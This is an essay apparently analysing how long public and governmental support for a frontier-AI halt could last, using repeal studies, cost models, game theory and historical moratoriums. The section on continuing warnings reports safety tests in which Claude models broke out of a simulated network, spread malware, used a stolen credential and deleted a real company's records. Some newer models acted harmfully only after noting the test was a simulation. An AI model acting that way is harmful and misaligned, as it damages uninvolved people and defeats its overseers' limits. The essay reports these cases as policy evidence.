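Broad support at the start may not protect a law from later changes. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend laws that diverse coalitions had written. Ragusa, by contrast, found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, though only over a long enough period. Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, whereas Ragusa counted only repealed provisions. A bipartisan AI halt might therefore last a long time while Congress kept changing its terms.

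Full-scale campaigns against a law are rare. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies only three major drives to repeal domestic policies since 1900, against Prohibition, part of a 1947 labour law and the Affordable Care Act. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded. But all three policies were unusually far-reaching and met intense opposition, and the same might be true of an AI halt.

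### What happens after a close referendum

Studies of repeal can't easily separate the effect of passing a law from the effect of the popularity that got it passed. To address this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, comparing American state referendums since 1900 that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. His dataset covers more than 800 policies. A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote probably has about as much support as one that wins 49.5%, so later differences between the two groups should mostly come from the result of the vote.

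Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in place 20 years later by more than 40 percentage points, and the effect was still that large after 40 years. A century after the vote, just under 80% of policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. If the policies that passed had disappeared at a constant rate, that rate would be only about 0.2% a year.

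Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy passed or that policies created their own support. His data best fit the explanation that the issue becomes less salient after the vote, so politicians leave the result alone whether the policy passed or failed. Polling on nuclear power suggests that fading attention could threaten an AI halt, but it can also protect one, because politicians might not want to reopen a question that most voters had forgotten.

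A halt on frontier AI would be easier to sustain if its opponents lost interest, but AI companies and their investors are unlikely to do so. State policies that received more news coverage before the vote, or directly affected more people, persisted less. An AI halt would also depend on what a rival government does, unlike most state policies.

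## Who would bear the costs of an AI halt and what would keep the danger in mind

Most of the restrictions that lasted for decades put little burden on the people who had to follow them. A halt on frontier AI would burden one industry heavily from the first day, while most other people would lose things that don't exist yet, such as medicines that better AI might have helped to discover. Voters notice a shrinking pension much sooner than the absence of a drug that was never developed. Political opposition to a halt could therefore be strongest near the start, even though the losses from it would grow every year.

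### Losses people would feel

Investors would be the first to lose money. According to Wachter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the industry to be spending trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that investment on this scale assumes models will keep improving. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also drafted the treaty described earlier, and his paper examines how governments could lose the ability to stop AI development. The data centres would still be useful during a halt, because existing models need chips to run. But share prices reflect the profits that investors expect from future models, so they would probably drop as soon as a halt looked likely. Many people who have never thought about superintelligence own these shares through a pension. Builders and chip-factory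 workers would also lose jobs, and they would know that the halt was the cause.

A large enough fall could cause a recession. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists recession among the ways a pause could backfire, and he worries that people would start to see life as a fight over limited resources. Governments would also collect less tax, and a shortage of revenue helped end Prohibition.

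These losses would ease with time. After ten years, many of the shares would belong to people who had bought them at the lower price, and most of the engineers would have found other work. Enforcement would add little to the total cost, since the first verification hardware for a US–China deal would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### Gains people would never see

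Economists disagree widely about how much growth a halt would prevent. Wachter infers from companies' spending that, if they expect at least to break even on their latest investments, they must expect productivity to rise about 2.7-fold in the near term. Wachter also cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. AI has improved a great deal since then, so his figure now looks low, but investors have been badly wrong about new technologies before.

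A long halt would cost more than any other restriction considered so far if Wachter is right, and almost nothing if Acemoglu is right. The halt would prevent anyone from finding out who was right, so economists could still be arguing about it in the fifteenth year, and voters would be unable to identify any income they had lost.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much it is worth paying to avoid the danger. As Stanford GSB (2026) explains, the US government generally values a life at $10 million when it writes safety rules, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the roughly $86,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* suggests that a risk of this size could justify spending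 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

Lost growth could soon exceed that budget. If Wachter's 2.7-fold rise took twenty years, it would add about 5% a year to output, and a halt that prevented it would cost more than 5% of GDP by the second year. But Jones's figure is for a 1% risk, and people who want a halt usually think the risk is far higher.

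Bostrom counts the cost of delay in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have 1,400 years if it succeeded, because everyone would then face the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if:

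(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

He then lets the risk fall while people wait. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ the current death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after a success (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

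wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The table applies this formula to a few cases. "Falls by 10% a year" means the remaining risk shrinks by a tenth each year.

| Risk if launched today | Falls by 5% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years |
| 80% | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years |
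| 95% | 21.3 years | 15.5 years | 10.2 years |

A halt of two decades makes sense in this model only if the danger is extreme and safety research is slow. Bostrom favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers would learn most once they could study the real system.

I would be wary of using these numbers to judge what voters would accept. The model leaves out future generations, which Bostrom defers to later work. Its arithmetic also implies that a plan to kill 97% of people at once would be worthwhile if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, and few people would vote for such a plan.

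The model is more useful for seeing who would lose most from waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live does best if the world waits nearly 13 years, while someone with 10 years left does best with a wait of about four months. Old and seriously ill people therefore have the strongest selfish reason to oppose a long halt. Bostrom notes that they may not act on it, since many care about their grandchildren. But patients' groups are well organised and attract public sympathy, and a few million people who believed a halt was keeping a cure from them might care about it as much as Cuban exiles cared about the embargo.

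That belief would take time to spread, because new medicines arrive slowly even without a halt. Bostrom expects even very capable AI to have little effect on death rates at first, since most treatments need long clinical trials. Better AI would suggest more drugs, but someone would still have to test them. Patients would therefore miss few treatments in the first several years of a halt.

Some supporters already present a pause as the safer route to growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose research group proposes a temporary US–China pause, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". This argument is probably a good way to win support for a short pause, but after fifteen years voters would want to know when to expect the growth.

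### Keeping the models people already use

If a halt left existing models in use, most people would lose nothing right away. Companies could keep building better software around those models, so products might improve for years after training stopped. Barnett recommends allowing continued use because it would reduce the material and political burden of a halt.

Governments could do this only if the existing models were safe enough. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, so controlling its use is much harder than preventing its creation. Withdrawing a widely used model would also be unpopular. *What Dario Wanted*, a personal essay, describes an American export-control order in June 2026 that took the two most capable models offline three days after their release. Their users had hardly had time to depend on them, unlike hospitals and schools that had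 used a model for five years.

How companies used their spare chips would matter too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause at different points in a rapid rise in AI capabilities. In the model, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual if companies move their research chips to safety work, but only half as fast as usual if they use all their chips to run existing models. Customers would probably prefer that companies run existing models, at least at first, but slower safety research would mean a longer halt.

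The model also shows that a month's pause helps most at the beginning of the rise. After about 15 to 17 months, pausing does more harm than good because people are then living alongside a system that is already dangerous. This result contradicts Bostrom's case for a late pause, although the paper acknowledges that his argument could reverse it if stronger models made safety research productive enough.

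Daily use of AI could plausibly undermine a halt eventually. People who work with a model every day run into its mistakes, and they would remember when each new version fixed some of them. Barnett expects dependence on AI to make the losses from restraint more visible, and thinks that dependence would be hard to reverse. He also expects companies to promise benefits from future systems whether or not those benefits are real.

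So far, though, familiarity has not produced much political demand for more AI. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These votes were partly about electricity and land, so they are weak evidence of what people think about better models. People also usually want an upgrade because they have seen someone else with one, and nobody would have one under a worldwide halt.

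In the early years, keeping existing models would probably protect support for a halt more than it weakened it. That could change later, because some of the present hostility to AI comes from fear of losing jobs and from the building of data centres, and a halt would reduce both. If people stopped resenting AI but still found it useful, a candidate who promised a better version might do well.

### What would happen to the industry's lobby

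AI companies and their investors built a large political operation in little more than a year. Much of its money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, Stan reports, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site.

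A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic has barred the use of its own donations on elections, though its chief executive personally gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Not all of this money should be counted as opposing a halt, though wanting stronger safeguards is far from wanting a halt.

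The spending achieved surprisingly little. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In a Democratic primary in New York, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races by late October. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

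Those results came when voters were paying attention. Lobbying matters more when they are not, and the industry spends heavily on it. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects that included export controls and safety standards. In the twelfth year of a halt, companies would immediately notice an amendment that raised a computing limit or exempted medical research, but few voters would.

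Barnett seems too hopeful in classing company influence as reversible, if that means a halt would make the AI lobby go away. Rich businessmen paid for the campaign against Prohibition even though it had closed the legal liquor trade. An AI halt would leave the companies open and selling their existing models. Some might even become more profitable, because they would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs. Politics is also cheap by the industry's standards. Even one trillion dollars of infrastructure spending would be more than 12,000 times the $79 million that super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

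A halt would probably divide the AI industry's lobby more than shrink it. Under the draft treaty, no newcomer could legally train a model to match the best existing ones, so today's leading companies would face no new competition at the top of the market, and some might come to like the halt. Chipmakers and investors in younger companies would still want it lifted. Their potential gain would not fade with time, because AI shares would jump on the day a government announced that training could resume.

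The companies could also use their products to argue against the halt. Barnett cites research on AI persuasion and one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Existing models are good enough for this kind of work.

### Pressure from rival states

The lobby's most useful argument appeals to fear of China. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies already say fifty different state laws would slow development and give China an advantage. Even if China had signed a halt, the companies could make much the same argument by claiming that China was cheating.

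Barnett thinks governments would accept a long halt only if they were confident that their rivals were obeying it too. That would require inspections, possibly of military sites. There is a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would agree to anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. For the halt to last decades, they and their successors would have to keep believing this.

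Other changes could make a halt harder to keep even if both governments still wanted it. AI development could spread to more countries, or fewer countries might follow Washington or Beijing. A war between the two would be worse, since each might hope to win it with better AI. Barnett thinks such changes would be difficult to reverse, and avoiding all of them for thirty years would be hard.

Technical progress would also make suspicion more reasonable. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to match a forbidden training run could fall below the draft treaty's approval threshold in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as a 60-fold saving in computation each year, and at that rate it would take less than 14 months. Restrictions on research should slow this progress, but neither government could be sure how much the other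 had learned in secret.

Boredom is therefore a smaller problem between governments than among voters. Defence ministries employ people to worry about what rivals might be doing, and those people would still be doing so in the twentieth year of a halt. Bostrom adds that accusations of cheating could start a conflict even if nobody had cheated.

### Why a successful halt would look unnecessary

If a halt works, the disaster it was meant to prevent never happens, and people may conclude that it was never going to happen. This is often called the prevention paradox. Epidemiologists first used the phrase in a slightly different sense, for a measure that greatly helps a population but does little for any one person in it.

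A simple calculation shows the mistake. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous, and that dangerous systems would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. If companies built those systems and ten years passed without a disaster, her estimate of the danger should fall from 50% to about 10%, because dangerous systems would go that long without one only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

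Under a halt, nobody builds the systems, so ten quiet years are just as likely whether or not the systems would have been dangerous. Someone who put the risk at 50% before the halt should still put it at 50%. But a quiet decade feels the same whether the systems ran safely or were never built, and plenty of people would lower their estimate to 10% anyway. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

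### Which warnings would continue

Without a catastrophe, people would need other reminders of the danger. In 2026 some of the most alarming ones came from safety tests. That September, Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, the company had asked a Claude model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

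One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. A halt would end most such tests, because there would be no new frontier models to release, but governments could still test old ones. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Criminals would also continue to misuse existing models.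 The discovery of a secret training run would frighten people far more than test results or criminal misuse, but it might also destroy the agreement.

Existing models would probably cause fewer alarming incidents as companies fixed known faults. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly saying that the test was a simulation. After ten years of repairs, old models might behave very well, and voters could easily take that as evidence that more capable models would too.

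These incidents also resemble the feared catastrophe only loosely, since the models kept to their assigned task, worked alone and did not try to hide what they were doing. Japan's smaller nuclear scares did not revive opposition to nuclear power, and a reckless old model might likewise fail to strengthen support for an AI halt.

The public learns about many of these incidents only because companies look for them and publish what they find. Anthropic explained in July that it had identified three of the four after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious.

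Anthropic now cites these failures as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI. Under a halt, disclosing such failures would give governments a reason to keep the company's most valuable work illegal, so Anthropic would have much less incentive to search for them as hard. Government testers would not have this conflict of interest, but they would need money and access to the models every year, even in years when they found nothing.

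## Whether support would erode or the halt would become permanent

People who worry about a long halt tend to fear one of two opposite outcomes. Some expect the halt to erode as voters forget why it began, its burdens add up and governments leave while the danger is as great as ever, so they will want to make it hard to leave. Others expect it to become permanent because no politician will want to be the one who allows frontier training again, so they will want to give it an end date.

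### Why governments might leave

Governments forget dangers less easily than voters do, so the erosion forecast needs a reason for governments to leave too.

In *The Coalition* (2025), staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty described earlier, compare a halt to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. They mean this as encouragement, since that alliance shows that enemies can work together against something worse. But they also write that "coalitions only last so long as their threat does".

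MIRI's seven historical examples of alliances run from the Greek league against Persia to the campaign against ISIS, and lasted between two and ten years. A decades-long halt would have to last longer than any of them. Most of those alliances ended after defeating their enemy, though, whereas the danger from AI would remain until somebody solved alignment. The alliance would depend on whether leaders still believed in that danger in year 20. MIRI concedes that people could object that the threat from AI isn't clear, external or defeatable.

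Peacetime treaties have lasted longer, but governments do leave them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews eight agreements on weapons and the environment. At least one government has announced its withdrawal from four of them:

- Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited warships since 1922.
- The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, after 30 years.
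- North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members don't recognise its withdrawal.
- The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined, and then gave notice again.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris agreement carried on without the country that left. The naval and missile treaties ended, because they restrained a contest between great powers and made little sense once one of those powers was free to compete. An AI halt would be much more like the naval and missile treaties.

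The ABM Treaty is probably the closest match to a halt on frontier AI, since both sides gave up a military technology that they could have developed further. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it, saying that it stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Fading interest had little to do with its end. The treaty lasted thirty years, which is fairly long for such an agreement, but some people want an AI halt to last longer.

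Others doubt that a halt would get even that far. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments increasingly associate AI with survival, influence and military advantage, and lack the trust a coordinated slowdown requires. One participant in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* expects a pause to hurt AI developers, but also expects motivated groups to look for other ways to build advanced systems, perhaps ones designed to escape notice. These groups now know that advanced AI is possible in principle, which nobody knew before the current methods worked.

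Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty to last as long as necessary but admit that this "may not be practical". A leader might fear a rival's secret project so much that leaving the treaty and building superintelligence first seemed less risky. She would be leaving because she took the danger seriously, so sustained concern about it would not necessarily stop her.

### A model of when a halt serves a country's interests

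Game theory can make the forecast that support would erode more precise. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's self-interest. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper's result also shows when a moratorium would stop serving that interest.

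In the model, two countries each decide whether to pause or race. Racing improves a country's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which is equally bad for both countries. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 1 − *W*, so *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get a payoff of −*C*, so a *C* of 3 means the disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

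If its rival is pausing, a country does best to pause too when:

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−k)) × L − 1

If its rival is racing, it does best to pause anyway when:

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^k − 1) × L − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and *L* is the country's chance of losing if both behave alike. *k* is (1 − *s*) ÷ σ and measures how much racing helps. Sigma (σ) is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a burst of speed is less likely to decide the outcome.

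For two evenly matched countries (*L* = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with σ = 0.1, *k* is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows how the thresholds shift when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Pausing is best if the rival pauses and *C* is at least | Pausing is best even if the rival races and *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
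| Smaller advantage for the winner (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The country is behind (*L* = 0.73) | 2.8 | 13.4 |

A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone would easily put *C* above 1.6, but the halt could fail if that belief weakens. Suppose both governments put *C* at 10 when the halt begins, and it halves every ten years. For nearly two years, each would pause whatever the other did. After that, each would pause only if it expected the other to. In year 27, *C* would fall below 1.6, and both would do better by racing.

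In the long middle period, the halt would depend on trust. If *C* had fallen to 5, both governments would still prefer a joint pause to a race. But if one wrongly concluded that the other was cheating and started to race, the other's best response would be to race too, and a mistake could therefore end a halt that both wanted to keep. Neither would then stop alone unless *C* rose above 8.9, so a partial return of the original fear would not be enough.

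*C* can also fall without anyone becoming less afraid, because it is measured relative to the value of winning. If better chips and more uses for AI doubled what a safe winner stood to gain, *C* would halve. If leaders came to believe after ten quiet years that racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for staying in a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

A country that has fallen behind needs a higher *C* to stay in the halt than an evenly matched one does, because it is more likely to lose if both keep pausing. A halt that freezes one side's lead is therefore more likely to collapse because the other side leaves. But preserving the American lead is one of the things that might persuade Washington to sign.

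The model has large gaps, many of which Roussel and colleagues point out. Each country chooses only once, so the model can't really show a halt weakening over time; the falling *C* above is an addition to it. It treats a country as a single rational actor, whereas an American president faces an election every four years. It also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a moratorium.

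They think *C* is now rising, and cite expert warnings, polls and government action since 2023. One of their examples is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. All this evidence comes from years in which AI was improving quickly and visibly, so it is weak evidence of what leaders would believe after a decade without frontier AI progress.

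### Why nobody might ever lift it

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*), argued that a temporary pause could extend itself. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a legal restriction that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He thought a pause lasting centuries was not particularly plausible but still worth worrying about.

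His argument starts with the condition for ending a pause. Many people fear that an AI system might hide its intentions even when experts examine it closely. If so, passing a test proves little, and it might be decades before developers could meet a requirement to prove their systems safe.

He adds that the longer a pause lasts, the more dangerous it looks to end it, because chips keep improving while nobody is allowed to use them for frontier training. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Lifting the limit all at once could then cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Politicians who foresaw this could extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger.

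Meanwhile, other people would gain reasons to keep the pause, including workers who feared for their jobs and anyone who preferred things as they were. Procrastination could also prolong it. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation has a selfish reason to wait a little longer, and a new generation with the same reason replaces it before the wait is over.

Some of this looks right. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their limits don't require proof, but they are still demanding. They include an alignment field with a track record of success over several years and an established consensus that its methods work. A field can't easily build that record without capable systems to work on, and a few respected sceptics could hold up a consensus for a long time. Every other problem that leaders want to solve first, such as unemployment,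 is another reason to wait.

Finke describes a test that shows how hard it is to be sure an AI system is safe. Developers paid people to try to make a system produce harmful output, and after 3,000 hours in total, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regulator who remembered this would be slow to approve any system.

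Some advocates also prefer not to decide in advance how a halt should end. *What happens after we stop AI* compares the situation to a house fire, which you put out before deciding whether to use the stove again. The essay proposes using the halt for social reforms, including better collective decision-making and new rights to deal with a human instead of a machine. These may be good ideas, but improving collective decision-making has no clear end point that could mark when to lift the halt. One reader replied that stopping AI without a plan would be bad policy, given how widely people already use it and how much money they have invested in it.

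### How well the permanence forecast holds up

The strongest objection is that a halt would be permanent only if every capable country kept to it. As training got cheaper, more countries could break the halt, and the rest would feel pressure to resume. Matthew Barnett agreed that this would be hard to prevent. In 2023 he put the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $1 million, and thought that much computation might eventually be enough to train human-level AI, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at the same amount. A permanent halt might therefore need ever tighter control over research and ordinary computers, and he feared it would take a global police state.

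People who replied to him thought governments would sooner give up the pause than build a police state to save it. If they are right, the repression needed to enforce the pause is a reason to expect support for it to erode.

Others pointed out that whole industries have stopped building without anything so drastic. For about 35 years from the late 1970s, nobody began building a new nuclear power station in the United States, largely because regulation had made them too expensive. The rest of the economy kept growing and the country stayed a democracy. But other countries kept building reactors, and reactors are much harder to hide than software. American companies eventually started building again, so the halt wasn't permanent.

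Governments could also reduce the risk of a sudden jump by raising the computing limit in small steps and watching what happened. They would have to agree on each step, and one country might still be tempted to jump ahead. Unused chips make voters nervous about resuming, but they would also increase the military value of doing so. Growing computing capacity could therefore strengthen public support for a halt while making governments more likely to break it.

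Matthew Barnett cited some moratoriums that ended quickly and others that turned into lasting bans. Scientists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules the following year, and the US government's 2014 pause on funding some research into more dangerous viruses ended in 2017. His examples of lasting bans include those on human cloning. He also included the 1958 halt in nuclear testing because a treaty followed in 1963, but the halt had collapsed before the treaty, which still let the superpowers test underground.

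Germany's nuclear phase-out is a good example of a temporary halt becoming permanent. Chancellor Angela Merkel at first suspended her extension of reactor lifetimes for only three months, but the suspension led to the full phase-out.

### What the earlier cases suggest

The table compares the restrictions from earlier sections. Its entries are greatly simplified, and the last row is a guess about an AI halt that leaves existing models in use.

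| Restriction | Who pays | Do reminders of the danger recur? | Are the costs visible? | How hard is exit? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 rules | Nearly everyone | Yes, daily figures | Very | Easy | Most ended within two years |
| US Prohibition | Drinkers, brewers, the Treasury | Fewer once saloons closed | Very | Very hard | Repealed after nearly 14 years |
| Iraq sanctions | Iraqis, some trading partners | Yes, disputes over inspections | Very | Hard, any permanent member could block it | Leaked for years, mostly lifted in 2003 |
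| US embargo on Cuba | Cubans, some US businesses | Occasionally | Barely, to most Americans | Hard, needs Congress | In force since 1962 |
| EU sanctions on Russia | European firms and energy users | Yes, the war | Yes | Easy, one member can refuse renewal | Renewed since 2014 |
| Nuclear bans in Italy and Sweden | Electricity users | Once, at Fukushima | When prices rise | Fairly easy | Relaxed, though Fukushima delayed it in Italy |
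| German nuclear phase-out | Electricity users | Once, at Fukushima | Yes, by 2022 | Harder with each closure | Completed in 2023 |
| Whaling moratorium | A shrinking industry | Rarely | Barely | Easy for one country, hard for the group | In force since 1986, with exceptions |
| Antarctic mining ban | Nobody yet | Rarely | No | Very hard | In force since 1998 |
| Swiss moratorium on modified crops | A few farmers | Rarely | Barely | Easy, it expires | Extended five times |
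| Nuclear testing halt | Weapons designers | Until 2017, in North Korea | Barely | Easy | Mostly intact since 1996, under strain |
| AI halt | Investors at first, patients later | Weakly, from older models | Sharply at first, then unclear | Depends on its terms | Unknown |

Across the table, measures that cost little tended to survive, as was also the case among the four long-lived bans. The main exception is European sanctions on Russia, which lasted despite their cost while a war nearby kept people aware of their purpose.

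Difficulty of exit predicts much less. A barrier matters most when opponents don't care enough to climb it, as with Cuba.

The best support for the permanence forecast comes from whaling and Swiss farming, where moratoriums meant to last until research was done continued after it was finished. That is almost exactly what Matthew Barnett predicted for AI. But countries gave up little by keeping those restrictions, and a country that broke them gained no power over its neighbours. After the first few years of an AI halt, voters might well feel that they were giving up little, but a government that expected a rival to resume would never feel that way.

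A restriction can also become permanent in law while eroding in practice. None of the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention has withdrawn from it. Yet the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972, secretly kept making biological weapons for years, as President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. If an AI halt were being violated in secret, voters would have no reason to stop supporting it, because nothing would seem to be wrong.

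### A worked projection of public support

A simple formula shows how fading alarm and growing costs might combine. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any AI data, except that the starting point borrows the 68% who backed the Sanders–Casar proposal in the Data for Progress poll. Support after *t* years is:

S(t) = B + (S₀ − B) × 2^(−t/h) − g × t

*S₀* is support at the start, here 68%. *B* is the support that would remain after the alarm had faded completely if the halt cost nothing, here 50%. The other 18 points come from the alarm and halve every *h* years. *g* is the support lost each year as the costs grow, here half a point. Studies of memory give such different rates that *h* could plausibly be 5 or 15 years, so the table shows both.

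| Years since the halt began | Support if *h* is 5 years | Support if *h* is 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 5 | 57% | 62% |
| 10 | 50% (49.5%) | 56% |
| 15 | 45% | 52% |
| 20 | 41% | 47% |
| 25 | 38% | 43% |
| 30 | 35% | 40% (39.5%) |

Support drops below half just before year 10 if people forget quickly and just before year 17 if they forget slowly. If a bare majority could end the halt, it might last no longer than that.

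A higher bar to repeal would make the halt last much longer. If opponents could end it only once support had fallen to 40%, it would last until around year 29 with slow forgetting and around year 22 with quick forgetting. In both cases, that is 12 years longer than if a bare majority could end it.

In practice, support can fall even further before a law is repealed. In 1932, the year before Prohibition was repealed, only about 26% of the *Literary Digest*'s respondents wanted to keep it. The formula reaches that level around year 48 with quick forgetting and year 51 with slow forgetting. A straight-line projection over half a century is unreliable, but the small gap between the two dates shows that the speed at which people forget hardly matters when a law is hard to repeal. Their alarm fades long before repeal, so the date depends mainly on the growing cost of the halt.

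If forgetting is slow and a reminder, such as a serious accident with an existing model, brings the alarm back to full strength every ten years, support first drops below half in year 27 instead of year 17. If each reminder restores only half of the alarm lost since the last peak, the majority lasts until year 19. Japan's experience with minor nuclear scares suggests that many reminders would be weaker than that.

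If people forget quickly, even full-strength reminders leave periods when support is below half. These last a few months before the reminder in year 10, about four years before the one in year 20, and nearly seven years before the one in year 30. An election in one of those periods could end the halt, even if most people would have supported it again a few years later. After year 36, the halt's accumulated cost lowers support by more than the 18 points a full-strength reminder adds, so even that reminder could no longer restore a majority.

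The permanence forecast fits the same formula with different numbers. If the halt never became more burdensome, *g* would be zero and support would settle just above *B*. If *B* were 60%, public opinion would then never end the halt, even if people completely forgot why it began. The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops seems close to this case. The 2026 polls can be used to estimate *S₀* roughly, but not *g* or *B*.

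## Terms of an agreement that affect how long support lasts

Negotiators can set the conditions for ending a halt, even though they can't control how quickly public alarm fades. In the projection above, making repeal harder extended the halt by 12 years. But governments are slower to sign an agreement they can't easily leave.

### Deciding when to loosen the limits

None of the eight treaty regimes that Finke surveyed has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. An AI agreement also needs criteria for ending the whole agreement, because most people who propose a halt want it to end eventually.

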